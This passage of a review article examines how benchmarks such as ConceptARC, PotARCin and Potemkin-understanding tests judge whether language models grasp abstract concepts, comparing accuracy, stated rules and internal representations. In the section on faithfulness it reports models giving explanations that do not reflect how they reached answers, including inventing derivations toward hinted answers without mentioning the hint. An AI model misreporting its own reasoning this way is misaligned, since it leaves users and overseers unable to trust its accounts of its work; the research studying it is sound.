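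*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes a solver that works very differently from a language model. It scored 20.5% on the original ConceptARC and did poorly on all three of these concepts too, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the tasks rather than in one type of system.

### Why did scores fall on the new tasks?

All eight models did worse on ConceptARC-100 than on the original ConceptARC. Their average score fell from 54.39% to 31.18%, but their ranking stayed roughly the same.

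One explanation for the drop is contamination, since the original tasks were public before any of these models came out. Mondorf and colleagues found the drop surprising because they judged the new tasks easier than the old ones, or at least no harder. They take it as possible further evidence that some models had seen the original tasks.

The new tasks may instead be harder for models, regardless of how hard people find them. The drop varied widely between concepts, which supports this explanation. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B fell by 58 percentage points on "count" but by less than two on "complete shape", and Gemma-4-31B did slightly better on the new "complete shape" tasks than on the old ones (70.8% compared with 70.0%). If a model had memorised the original set, we would expect its accuracy to fall on every concept, because all the tasks were published together. Contamination may still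 account for part of the drop, but differences between the tasks probably account for much of it, at least for "count".

Because the generator can express all 160 original rules as programs, researchers could use it to produce fresh grids for the same rules. If accuracy on those grids were much lower than on the published ones, the models had probably memorised answers. If accuracy stayed the same, the drop on ConceptARC-100 would have more to do with the new rules. This comparison would not detect whether a model had memorised the original rules themselves. Giving the original tasks and ConceptARC-100 to the same group of people would show whether the new tasks are really no harder for humans.

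### Learning a rule from more examples

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the three demonstrations from each of the 1,600 tasks. VARC treats each grid as an image and has about 18 million adjustable weights, compared with billions in the reasoning models. During training, it learned a separate set of numbers to represent each task's rule. It got 17.59% of the test inputs right and fully solved only 2% of the tasks.

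The researchers then used the generator to increase the number of training examples from three to 24 per task. The retrained network got 77.4% of the same test inputs right and fully solved 58.3% of the tasks, which is better than any of the reasoning models. If its successes on the ten test inputs in each task had been independent, it would have fully solved only about 8% of the tasks (0.774¹⁰).

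This result shows that even a small network can learn many of the rules and apply them consistently, given enough examples. It also fits the idea that three demonstrations leave too many possible rules, since each extra example can eliminate some. But the comparison is uneven, because the reasoning models saw only three demonstrations and had no training on the tasks. Giving Qwen3.5-27B all 24 examples would show whether it also needed more examples.

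VARC's score also shows why consistency is limited evidence that a system has a concept. The network had 24 examples of every rule in the test, so the test measured how well it had learned 1,600 separate rules. Someone who has the concept "inside" can apply it in a new rule after seeing two or three examples. To test VARC for that ability, researchers would have to leave some "inside and outside" tasks out of its training, then see whether it learned their rules from fewer examples than a network that had never trained on the concept.

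## Can a system's stated rule show which concept it used?

A tester can narrow down the rules a system might be following by varying the tasks, but can also ask the system to state its rule. Beger and colleagues did this with three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They posted the study in October 2025 and later revised and retitled it. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are more useful for understanding the method than for judging what the best current systems can do.

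For each of ConceptARC's 480 test inputs, a model had to give an output grid and state its rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the demonstrations without using that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. They also classified the rules people had written for the 2023 ConceptARC study this way.

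### Four rules for one task

In one task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid and keep the rest. A person and the three models described the rule differently.

| Solver | Stated rule, in brief | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the highest and lowest coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
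| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini could sort by colour number because the models received each grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on up to 9. The digits are arbitrary labels, but Gemini's rule treats them as quantities. The rule happened to fit all the demonstrations, though Gemini's output for the test grid was wrong.

Suppose a grid has three bars of equal size stacked with yellow (coded as 4) at the top, blue (1) in the middle and red (2) at the bottom. The intended rule leaves the blue bar. Gemini's rule removes the two bars with the lowest numbers, blue and red, and leaves the yellow bar. If yellow were coded as 1 and blue as 4, the picture would be the same, but Gemini's rule would leave the blue bar and look correct.

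Another task asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colour numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This has nothing to do with the middle, but it fitted the demonstrations and gave the right output. Gemini stated a very similar rule and also gave the right output. A tester who looked only at the grids would have credited both models with the concept "center".

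### Accuracy compared with stated rules

Without tools, o3 scored 77.1% with text input, against 73% for people. The main analysis of rules uses runs in which the models could write and run Python code, where o3 scored 75.6%. In those runs, 20.9% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule and 6.3% with an incorrect one, about 27% in total. The total was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

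A system can state an incorrect rule and still produce a correct grid by luck. In one task, the only two plausible outputs are a cyan line along the top or a cyan line down the right side, so a solver that has missed the rule will still be right about half the time.

When given images, the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Combining the published percentages for correct and incorrect grids gives the share of all 480 answers in which each model stated the intended rule.

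| Model and input (with code) | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

o3's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower with images than with text, but it stated the intended rule only about 17 points less often. If we judge o3's grasp of the concepts by its stated rules, accuracy overstated it in text and understated it in images.

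Claude is an exception in text. Some of its correct grids came with other rules, but about 30% of its wrong grids came with the intended one, so its accuracy was roughly equal to the share of all its grids that came with the intended rule. Its accuracy was 20 points below o3's, yet it stated the intended rule just as often. Formatting explains a small part of the accuracy gap, since Claude's score rises to 59.2% if the tester accepts correct grids in a format other than the one requested.

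### How reliable are the classifications?

One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the difficult cases. As a check, four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules. On average, two annotators agreed 84.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. That is good enough to support a difference as large as 27% versus 7%, unless the annotators' errors consistently favoured people.

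The human figure is less certain. About 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and the 7% figure is calculated as if none of these were unintended or incorrect. Leaving them out raises the figure to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because people who leave the box empty or write something vague often just haven't bothered to explain. But the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The 2023 study also kept no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so nobody can tell how often people found the intended rule but made a mistake in the grid.

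People also saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits, so people had no colour numbers to exploit. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that other researchers had inferred humanlike abstraction from high scores on this same text format, and that their own study challenges that inference. This justifies their use of the format, but it doesn't make the 27% and the 7% a fair measure of how differently models and people think.

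The class of a model's rule often changed between repeated runs, but the overall shares stayed about the same, so the percentages are more reliable than any single example. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 inputs (86%), compared with 57% in the single run in the table. So for many inputs, o3 could find the intended rule but did not state it in every run.

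### Why are images so much harder?

Without code, o3's accuracy was 77.1% with text and 5.6% with images. Code raised the image score to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. The annotators found such errors in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had already found that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4.

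Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate seeing from reasoning. They had a model describe each image separately, so that it could not compare them, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. On Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%.

Their most striking result comes from ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22% on its own, 34.5% with its own descriptions of the images, and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, not much higher. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning once another model had described the images.

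Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This figure is weaker evidence because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake. If a model misread a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, they counted only the perception error. The method also assumes that the written reasoning shows where the model went wrong.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) separated finding an ARC rule from applying it. When OpenAI's o4-mini applied rules to grids given as text, it scored 42.5% with rules it had found from text and 45.5% with rules it had found from images. When it applied the image-based rules to grids shown as images, it scored 25%. This supports the idea that a model can find a rule in a picture and still be unable to apply it.

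The two studies disagree on one point, because o3 stated the intended rule less often with images than with text. One possible reason for the disagreement is that o4-mini saw the demonstrations again as text when it applied its rule, so it could compensate for errors in the rule's details. In both studies, though, reading and drawing the grid is a large auxiliary demand, so a wrong grid in the image format is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

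### Does a model use the rule it states?

All these results assume that the stated rule is related to how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule that came with it. It did in more than 90% of the cases they examined for every model and format, and in 98.1% for o3 with text. They conclude that the rules are reasonable stand-ins for the models' reasoning.

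*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests which look only at a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. For example, a model might find the right grid through a shortcut, then state the intended rule because it sounds plausible. The rule and the grid would match because the intended rule also gives the right grid. A match is more informative when the model states a peculiar rule and its grid is wrong in exactly the way that rule predicts.

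The check was also lenient for images. In about a fifth of its image answers, o3 gave an intended rule but a wrong grid, yet the annotators judged that 97.4% of its rules and grids matched. They presumably blamed most of the discrepancies on misreading.

Other research has found models giving explanations that don't match what they did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that when researchers put hints about the answer into prompts, models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer and never mention the hint.

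Much of this research concerns the long chains of steps that reasoning models write before answering, whereas Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as part of the answer. Findings on these chains are mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

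A model may also follow a rule that it cannot state. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models on sorting texts by simple rules. GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of the ten rules, even after extra training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The direct measure often gave better results, so having to judge the sentences was an auxiliary demand. Having to explain a grid rule may also be an auxiliary demand.

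A model may even answer correctly without using a general rule. *MIRAGE: Evaluating and Explaining Inductive Reasoning Process in Language Models* (2024), which is unrelated to the similarly named study of missing images, found that language models could often answer a new case correctly without being able to infer the rule, by relying on examples that closely resembled that case. Such a model would have to make up a rule if asked for one.

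### Using explanations to predict behaviour

There is a more demanding way to test explanations than checking them against the answer they came with. If an explanation is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

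gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model can draw on some information about its own workings.

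But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models that made predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These figures come from yes-or-no choices, so they may not apply to rules for ARC grids, which are much more detailed. They still suggest that a stated rule is useful evidence about what a model will do, but has a sizeable chance of being wrong.

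An intended rule is probably weaker evidence of what a model did than a strange one. People's explanations often mention objects, tops and middles, so a model trained on them could state such a rule whatever it had done, just as Claude described carrying the 1. It is less likely to mention sorting shapes by colour number unless it did something similar. If so, the 27% for o3 may be too low. The figure could also be too high, since a model that works with digits might describe a general idea clumsily, in terms of cells and values.

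Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary test of the role of the colour numbers that did not rely on explanations. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ? in the public evaluation tasks of the original ARC and gave both versions to GPT-5.2, a later model than the three in the main study. Its accuracy in two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. They suggest that the model was overfitted to the digits and may have used numerical shortcuts. However, grids of punctuation marks are also less familiar and could simply be harder to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would change the numerical order of the colours but keep the format.

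### Is an unintended rule a fault?

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and knowledge, complains that these tasks expect the solver to work out what the author had in mind. The complaint has some force, because the prompt called for the rule that described the demonstrations, and an unintended rule does that. ARC also relies on an unstated convention that a simple rule about objects, numbers and shapes is better than a complicated one. A person who has taken puzzle tests will probably assume this, but a model may not.

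Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as mismatches with the humanlike abstraction that ARC's designer set out to measure, rather than as errors. They accept that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they think systems will need to share people's abstractions to generalise and explain themselves in ways that people understand.

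In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf object to treating the human way of solving a problem as the only competent one, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism". On their view, competence depends on how general the method is, not on how closely it resembles human thinking. A model that learned a general method of addition different from the one people use would be able to add, perhaps better than people do, whereas a model that only looked up memorised sums would not.

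Some unintended rules meet that standard better than others. In one task, the solver must identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells relative to the box around it. Covering part of a shape lowers its density, and the rule would have worked on all three test inputs. But it would fail if the bottom shape were nearly whole and a shape above it were thin or full of holes.

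Gemini's rule for a task about "inside and outside" is harder to dismiss. It removed a magenta cell if the cell touched a black area that extended to the edge of the grid. Being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is quite a good definition of being outside, and it works for walls of any shape. But in a solid three-by-three magenta block, the centre cell touches only other magenta cells, so the rule would wrongly leave it in place. Gemini seems to have had part of a general concept, but it described cells where a person would have described objects.

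The three-way classification puts both rules in the same class, although the second is much closer to the concept. A more informative classification would record separately whether a rule matches the intended one and how widely it works. Sorting by colour number neither matches the intended rule nor works widely. A precise definition of "outside" in terms of paths to the edge would work widely, and there seems little reason to say that a system that used it consistently lacks the concept.

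Whether the first count matters depends on what people want from the system. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to explain away their successes. That is reasonable when someone can check each result, as with a mathematical proof. Mitchell, who co-wrote the rule study, wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust a system where checking is harder. A general but unfamiliar rule could also earn that trust if people had tested it widely enough. But they would find it harder to foresee where it might fail, because their own sense of which cases are alike would be a poor guide.

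## What is learned by testing several uses of one rule?

A tester can ask a system to state a rule, apply it to a grid, or use it in other ways. A person who knows what a haiku is can usually define, recognise and write one, and repair a faulty one. Each of these abilities is therefore good evidence of the others in a person, but may be much weaker evidence in a language model.

### Potemkin understanding

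In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) note that a high exam mark usually shows that a student understands a subject, even though the exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions. They argue that this is because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

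The argument also has a formal version. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. But the definition covers only interpretations that people might hold, so a machine with a different one could also answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

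Suppose that, in the letter-string problems, people who misunderstand the change from abc to abd always either copy the d or replace the whole string with abd. The single target ijk is then a keystone for people, because the answer ijl rules out both mistakes. It is not a keystone for a machine that might be changing the third letter instead of the last, because that would also produce ijl.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid tests of language models if the models' possible interpretations of a concept are the same as people's. Strictly, it is enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. Without that assumption, a score of 95% still predicts about 95% on more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concept in other ways.

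### Defining a concept and using it

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said no.

To find out how common such gaps are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write examples under extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing.

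The 0.55 is double the rate at which the models misjudged examples, which was about 28%. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no judgements right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". They did not double the 40% failure rates for writing and editing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it wrongly halves all three rates.

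A better objection to the keystones in the post is that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. When they also required several correct judgements, the models' performance on further judgements improved only modestly. But they have no human scores for comparison, only examples of mistakes they think people who understood the concept would not make. According to the post, people would probably not fail as often as the models did, and the result is some evidence that models generalise poorly.

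The breakdown by subject suggests that some failures had other causes. Gemini 2.0 failed all its writing tasks in game theory. Such a task might require it to invent a game in which the best strategy is to choose one action with a specified probability, and a model could know what such a strategy is but get the arithmetic wrong. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but misjudged about 31% of the examples it had to classify. Those were Reddit posts that three psychologists had labelled by majority vote, and some of the labels may be debatable.

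Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for contradictions, which don't depend on anyone's labels. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

In a broader version, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grades were inconsistent with the answers about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the method counts every slip as a misunderstanding, even when a model understands what a second cousin is and only miscounts the generations.

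### Five uses of one grid rule

ARC tasks avoid debatable labels because the intended rule can be written exactly as a program. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the Potemkin method to the 400 public training tasks of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. It kept Mancoridis and colleagues' four uses (defining, classifying, generating and editing) and added a fifth, inversion, in which the solver works backwards from an output to an input.

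Each task has two programs that make automatic scoring possible. A generator produces new input-output pairs that follow the task's rule, and a verifier turns any valid input into the correct output. Many of the verifiers come from *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024), and others come from a contest to write the shortest possible programs for ARC tasks. Beger and colleagues checked these verifiers against the original examples and about 300 generated pairs per task. At least one verifier passed for 394 of the tasks, and Beger and colleagues wrote verifiers for the other six themselves.

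One of the tasks uses grids of three cells by three. Each row of the input has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Suppose that a grey cell on the left gives a red row, one in the middle a yellow row and one on the right a green row. The solver sees the demonstrations each time, and the five tests might look like this:

| Use | What the solver also receives | An answer that passes |
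|---|---|---|
| Definition | A test input | A Python program that finds the grey cell in each row and fills the row with the matching colour |
| Classification | Five pairs, one with grey at left, left, right and rows of red, red, yellow | "Invalid" for this pair, and the right verdict on the other four |
| Constrained generation | Nothing more | A new pair, such as grey in the middle of every row and three yellow rows |
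| Editing | The faulty pair from the classification test | The same pair with a green last row |
| Inversion | An output with rows of green, red, yellow | An input with grey at right, left, middle |

For the definition, the solver's program must produce the right output for the demonstrations, the test input and the roughly 300 generated pairs. For classification, the tester already knows which pairs are valid. For the other three uses, the tester runs the verifier on the solver's input grid and checks that the result matches the output grid, so more than one answer can be right. In the editing test, for example, the solver could instead leave the last row yellow and move its grey cell to the middle. The solver may change up to 70% of the cells in either grid, which is a loose limit.

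Some of the faulty pairs are wrong answers that people gave to the same task in an earlier study. Others combine an input with another input's output, contain a patch of the wrong colour, or come from a task with a similar rule or from a verifier that the researchers deliberately damaged.

The test is fair only if the generator stays close to the demonstrations. An alternative generator for the grey-cell task makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. That rule also fits the demonstrations, but a solver who sees only them has no reason to expect it. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on examples from this broader set of generators, accuracy fell to about 3%.

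### How much do scores fall?

Beger and colleagues tested five models, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. They ran every test twice and counted a task as fully passed only if the model passed all five uses in the same run.

| Model | Ordinary ARC test | Hardest of the five uses | All five uses | All five if unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
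| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 42.4% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Scores drop from the ordinary test to all five uses by between 25 percentage points, for Kimi, and 52, for MiniMax. The ranking also changes. Kimi comes last on the ordinary test, but on all five uses it scores about the same as Claude and almost twice as high as MiniMax. Gemini and Claude are nearly level on the ordinary test but about 21 points apart on all five uses.

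Kimi's results suggest that an ordinary ARC score can also understate what a model has worked out. For 64.5% of the tasks, it wrote a program that worked on hundreds of grids, but it produced the single output grid required by the ordinary test only 63.4% of the time.

The tester checks some uses more strictly than others. Definition and classification were generally the hardest and inversion the easiest, but a program has to work on hundreds of grids while an inversion has to work on only one. Models also tended to pass the generation and inversion tests with the simplest acceptable grids.

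### Do five hurdles explain the drop?

A model that passes each use 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) if its successes are independent. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each model, calculated as the product of its five separate scores. Every model beat its baseline by 7 to 19 points, probably because some tasks are easier than others, as in ConceptARC-100.

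Comparing the drop with the baseline therefore doesn't show a special kind of failure, because unconnected errors would have produced an even larger drop. To establish that testing several uses reveals something new, the researchers need to show that it finds failures that repeating one use would miss.

Beger and colleagues ran that comparison on 20 tasks for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing a single use five times, averaged over the uses. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.030), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

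This is weak support for testing many uses. About four-fifths of the failure rate would have appeared without varying the use, and the advantage depends heavily on constrained generation, which is especially erratic. Without that use, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. However, the choice of tasks may hide the method's main benefit, because the 20 tasks excluded any whose grid GPT-5.4 could solve but whose program it could never write. A fairer comparison would start from tasks the model had passed on the ordinary test.

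The same 20 tasks show that passing one set of test items can be misleading. When Beger and colleagues drew ten new sets for each task, GPT-5.4 passed 70% of the sets overall but failed at least one set on 15 tasks. The failures came from the four uses of the rule other than writing a program. The programs it wrote were reliable, and testing them on up to 10,000 extra grids never changed whether they were judged correct.

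The models also solved different sets of tasks when the test was repeated. GPT-5.4 fully passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. Kimi fully passed 162 and 147, with 102 in both. The totals are therefore much more stable than the result on any one task, so a tester needs several runs to find out whether a model has a particular rule.

### When a model contradicts its own program

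A contradiction between a correct program and a wrong answer is better evidence of a gap, because it shows that the model found a working rule at least once. For each program that solved all of a task's original examples, Beger and colleagues checked whether it agreed with the same model's answers on classification, generation and inversion. The programs agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones.

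They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the 21.1% doesn't measure how often. A fully correct program always disagrees with a wrong answer, so the figure would be zero if every program were perfect. It is above zero because some programs solve the original examples but are wrong about other grids.

The published counts allow a more useful calculation, which is how often a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer.

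| Use | ARC training tasks | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (each pair) | 7% | 19% |
| Constrained generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

About 7% of all answers on the familiar ARC tasks were wrong and contradicted the program, compared with 20% on P-ARC, a set of new tasks that the researchers wrote. The P-ARC figures come from far fewer cases.

The contradictions also have two possible explanations. Beger and colleagues asked for each use in a fresh conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time, as could also happen with the separate test inputs of ConceptARC-100. Or it may have found the right rule both times and misapplied it. A tester could find out which by giving the model its own correct program before asking for the other uses. The problem would be finding the rule reliably if the contradictions disappeared, and applying it if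 they remained.

### New tasks

The public ARC tasks favour the models, since the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 and a predecessor of GPT-5.4 reportedly included some of them. For P-ARC, Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks by hand, with rules about concepts such as gravity, symmetry and paths between objects.

Ordinary accuracy on these ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude. Claude passed all five uses in only 8% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 6%, Gemini in 4%, Kimi in 2% and MiniMax in 1%. With 100 attempts per model, these differences are too small to establish a ranking. Claude's 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 15% and MiniMax's from 0.2% to 5.4%. Writing the program was the hardest use for every model, and even Claude succeeded only 25% of the time.

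The models also did badly at classification. They accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong outputs that people had made for these tasks, probably because human mistakes often come from a rule close to the right one. Some "wrong" pairs may also be right under an unintended rule. A model that called every pair invalid would have scored 16%, better than MiniMax's 14% and not much worse than Gemini's 19%.

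The lower scores on P-ARC don't measure how much having seen the public tasks helped the models, because the new tasks are probably harder. The researchers roughly estimate that the new tasks are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1 and easier than those in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. They showed each task to team members, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one who had not written it found the right output.

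Nobody has tested people on all five uses for either set of tasks. This is a serious gap because the Potemkin argument is about failures that a person who passed the first test would not make. People would probably find it easy to recolour one row of a faulty grid, but many who understand the grey-cell rule cannot write a Python program. Programming is a smaller obstacle for the models. About 84% of their failed programs for the ARC tasks ran and produced a wrong grid, rather than failing to load or crashing. Beger and colleagues attribute these failures to a wrong rule, though an ordinary programming mistake can also produce a wrong grid.

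The scores also depend on how much the models reason. The researchers generally used low reasoning settings to limit costs. Even so, Claude used about twice as many tokens on P-ARC as Gemini or GPT-5.4. When they turned off Claude's reasoning in an extra run on the ARC tasks, the share of tasks on which it passed all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Higher settings might raise the scores, so these results don't show the best that these five models can do.

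### Illusion or uneven understanding?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has only the illusion of understanding if it can define a concept but cannot use it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) agree that a language model's good explanation does not guarantee good performance, but they object to calling the explanation an illusion. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and recognised that its own rhyme had failed, so there was some understanding behind its explanation.

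Their alternative is that a language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and those that explain a rule may have little connection with those that apply it. On this view, a tester should judge each use of the rule separately and not infer one from another.

The two positions lead to much the same practical advice. Anyone who wants a model to write ABAB poems should test it on writing them, however well it can explain rhyme. The positions differ over what a failure means. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the poem could have failed because the model had no sound mechanism for rhyming, or because it had one that stayed inactive, worked on the wrong information or was overridden by a less reliable one. All of these could produce the same bad rhyme, so a tester cannot tell from the poem alone which happened.

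## Can a look inside the system settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Looking inside a model might show whether it wrote a bad rhyme because it had no mechanism for rhyming or because it had one but failed to use it. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, for each word. Researchers with access to these numbers can compare them between prompts, or change them and see how this affects the answer.

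### Two kinds of evidence

Suppose a model solves some grid tasks that require recolouring the objects inside a box, and others that require recolouring the objects above a line. A researcher finds that the model's representations of the "inside" tasks resemble one another more than they resemble its representations of the "above" tasks. This is correlational evidence that the model represents the concept "inside". The evidence is limited because the "inside" tasks also all have a box in the picture, and the similarity may reflect the boxes. Even if the model does represent "inside", it might not use that representation to produce its answers.

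To get causal evidence, the researcher has to intervene. They might take a grid with both a box and a line, give the model demonstrations of the "inside" rule, and replace part of its internal representation with the corresponding part from an "above" task. If the model now recolours the objects above the line, that part of the representation helps determine which rule it applies. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions as one of the most direct ways to test whether an internal feature causes a model's behaviour or merely accompanies it.

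### How models group grid tasks

Mondorf and colleagues looked for correlational evidence in models they had tested on ConceptARC-100. They recorded each model's representation at the end of the third demonstration, when the model should have enough information to work out the rule. They did this with eight sets of demonstrations per task and averaged the results.

They labelled each task with its intended concept and with the layout, selector and action that the generator had used to build it. For each type of label, they calculated a separation score:

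separation score = probability that a task is closer to a task with the same label than to one with a different label

Chance gives a score of 50%. The score for action would be 100% if every task were closer to all the other tasks with the same action, such as recolouring, than to any task with a different action.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
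| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In its early layers, Qwen3.5-27B grouped tasks mainly by layout. Grouping by action, meaning what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving, peaked at layer 39. By then it was stronger than grouping by the benchmark's concepts, but it was still loose. In more than a quarter of the comparisons, a task with a different action was closer than one with the same action. VARC, the small network trained from scratch, grouped tasks by action more strongly.

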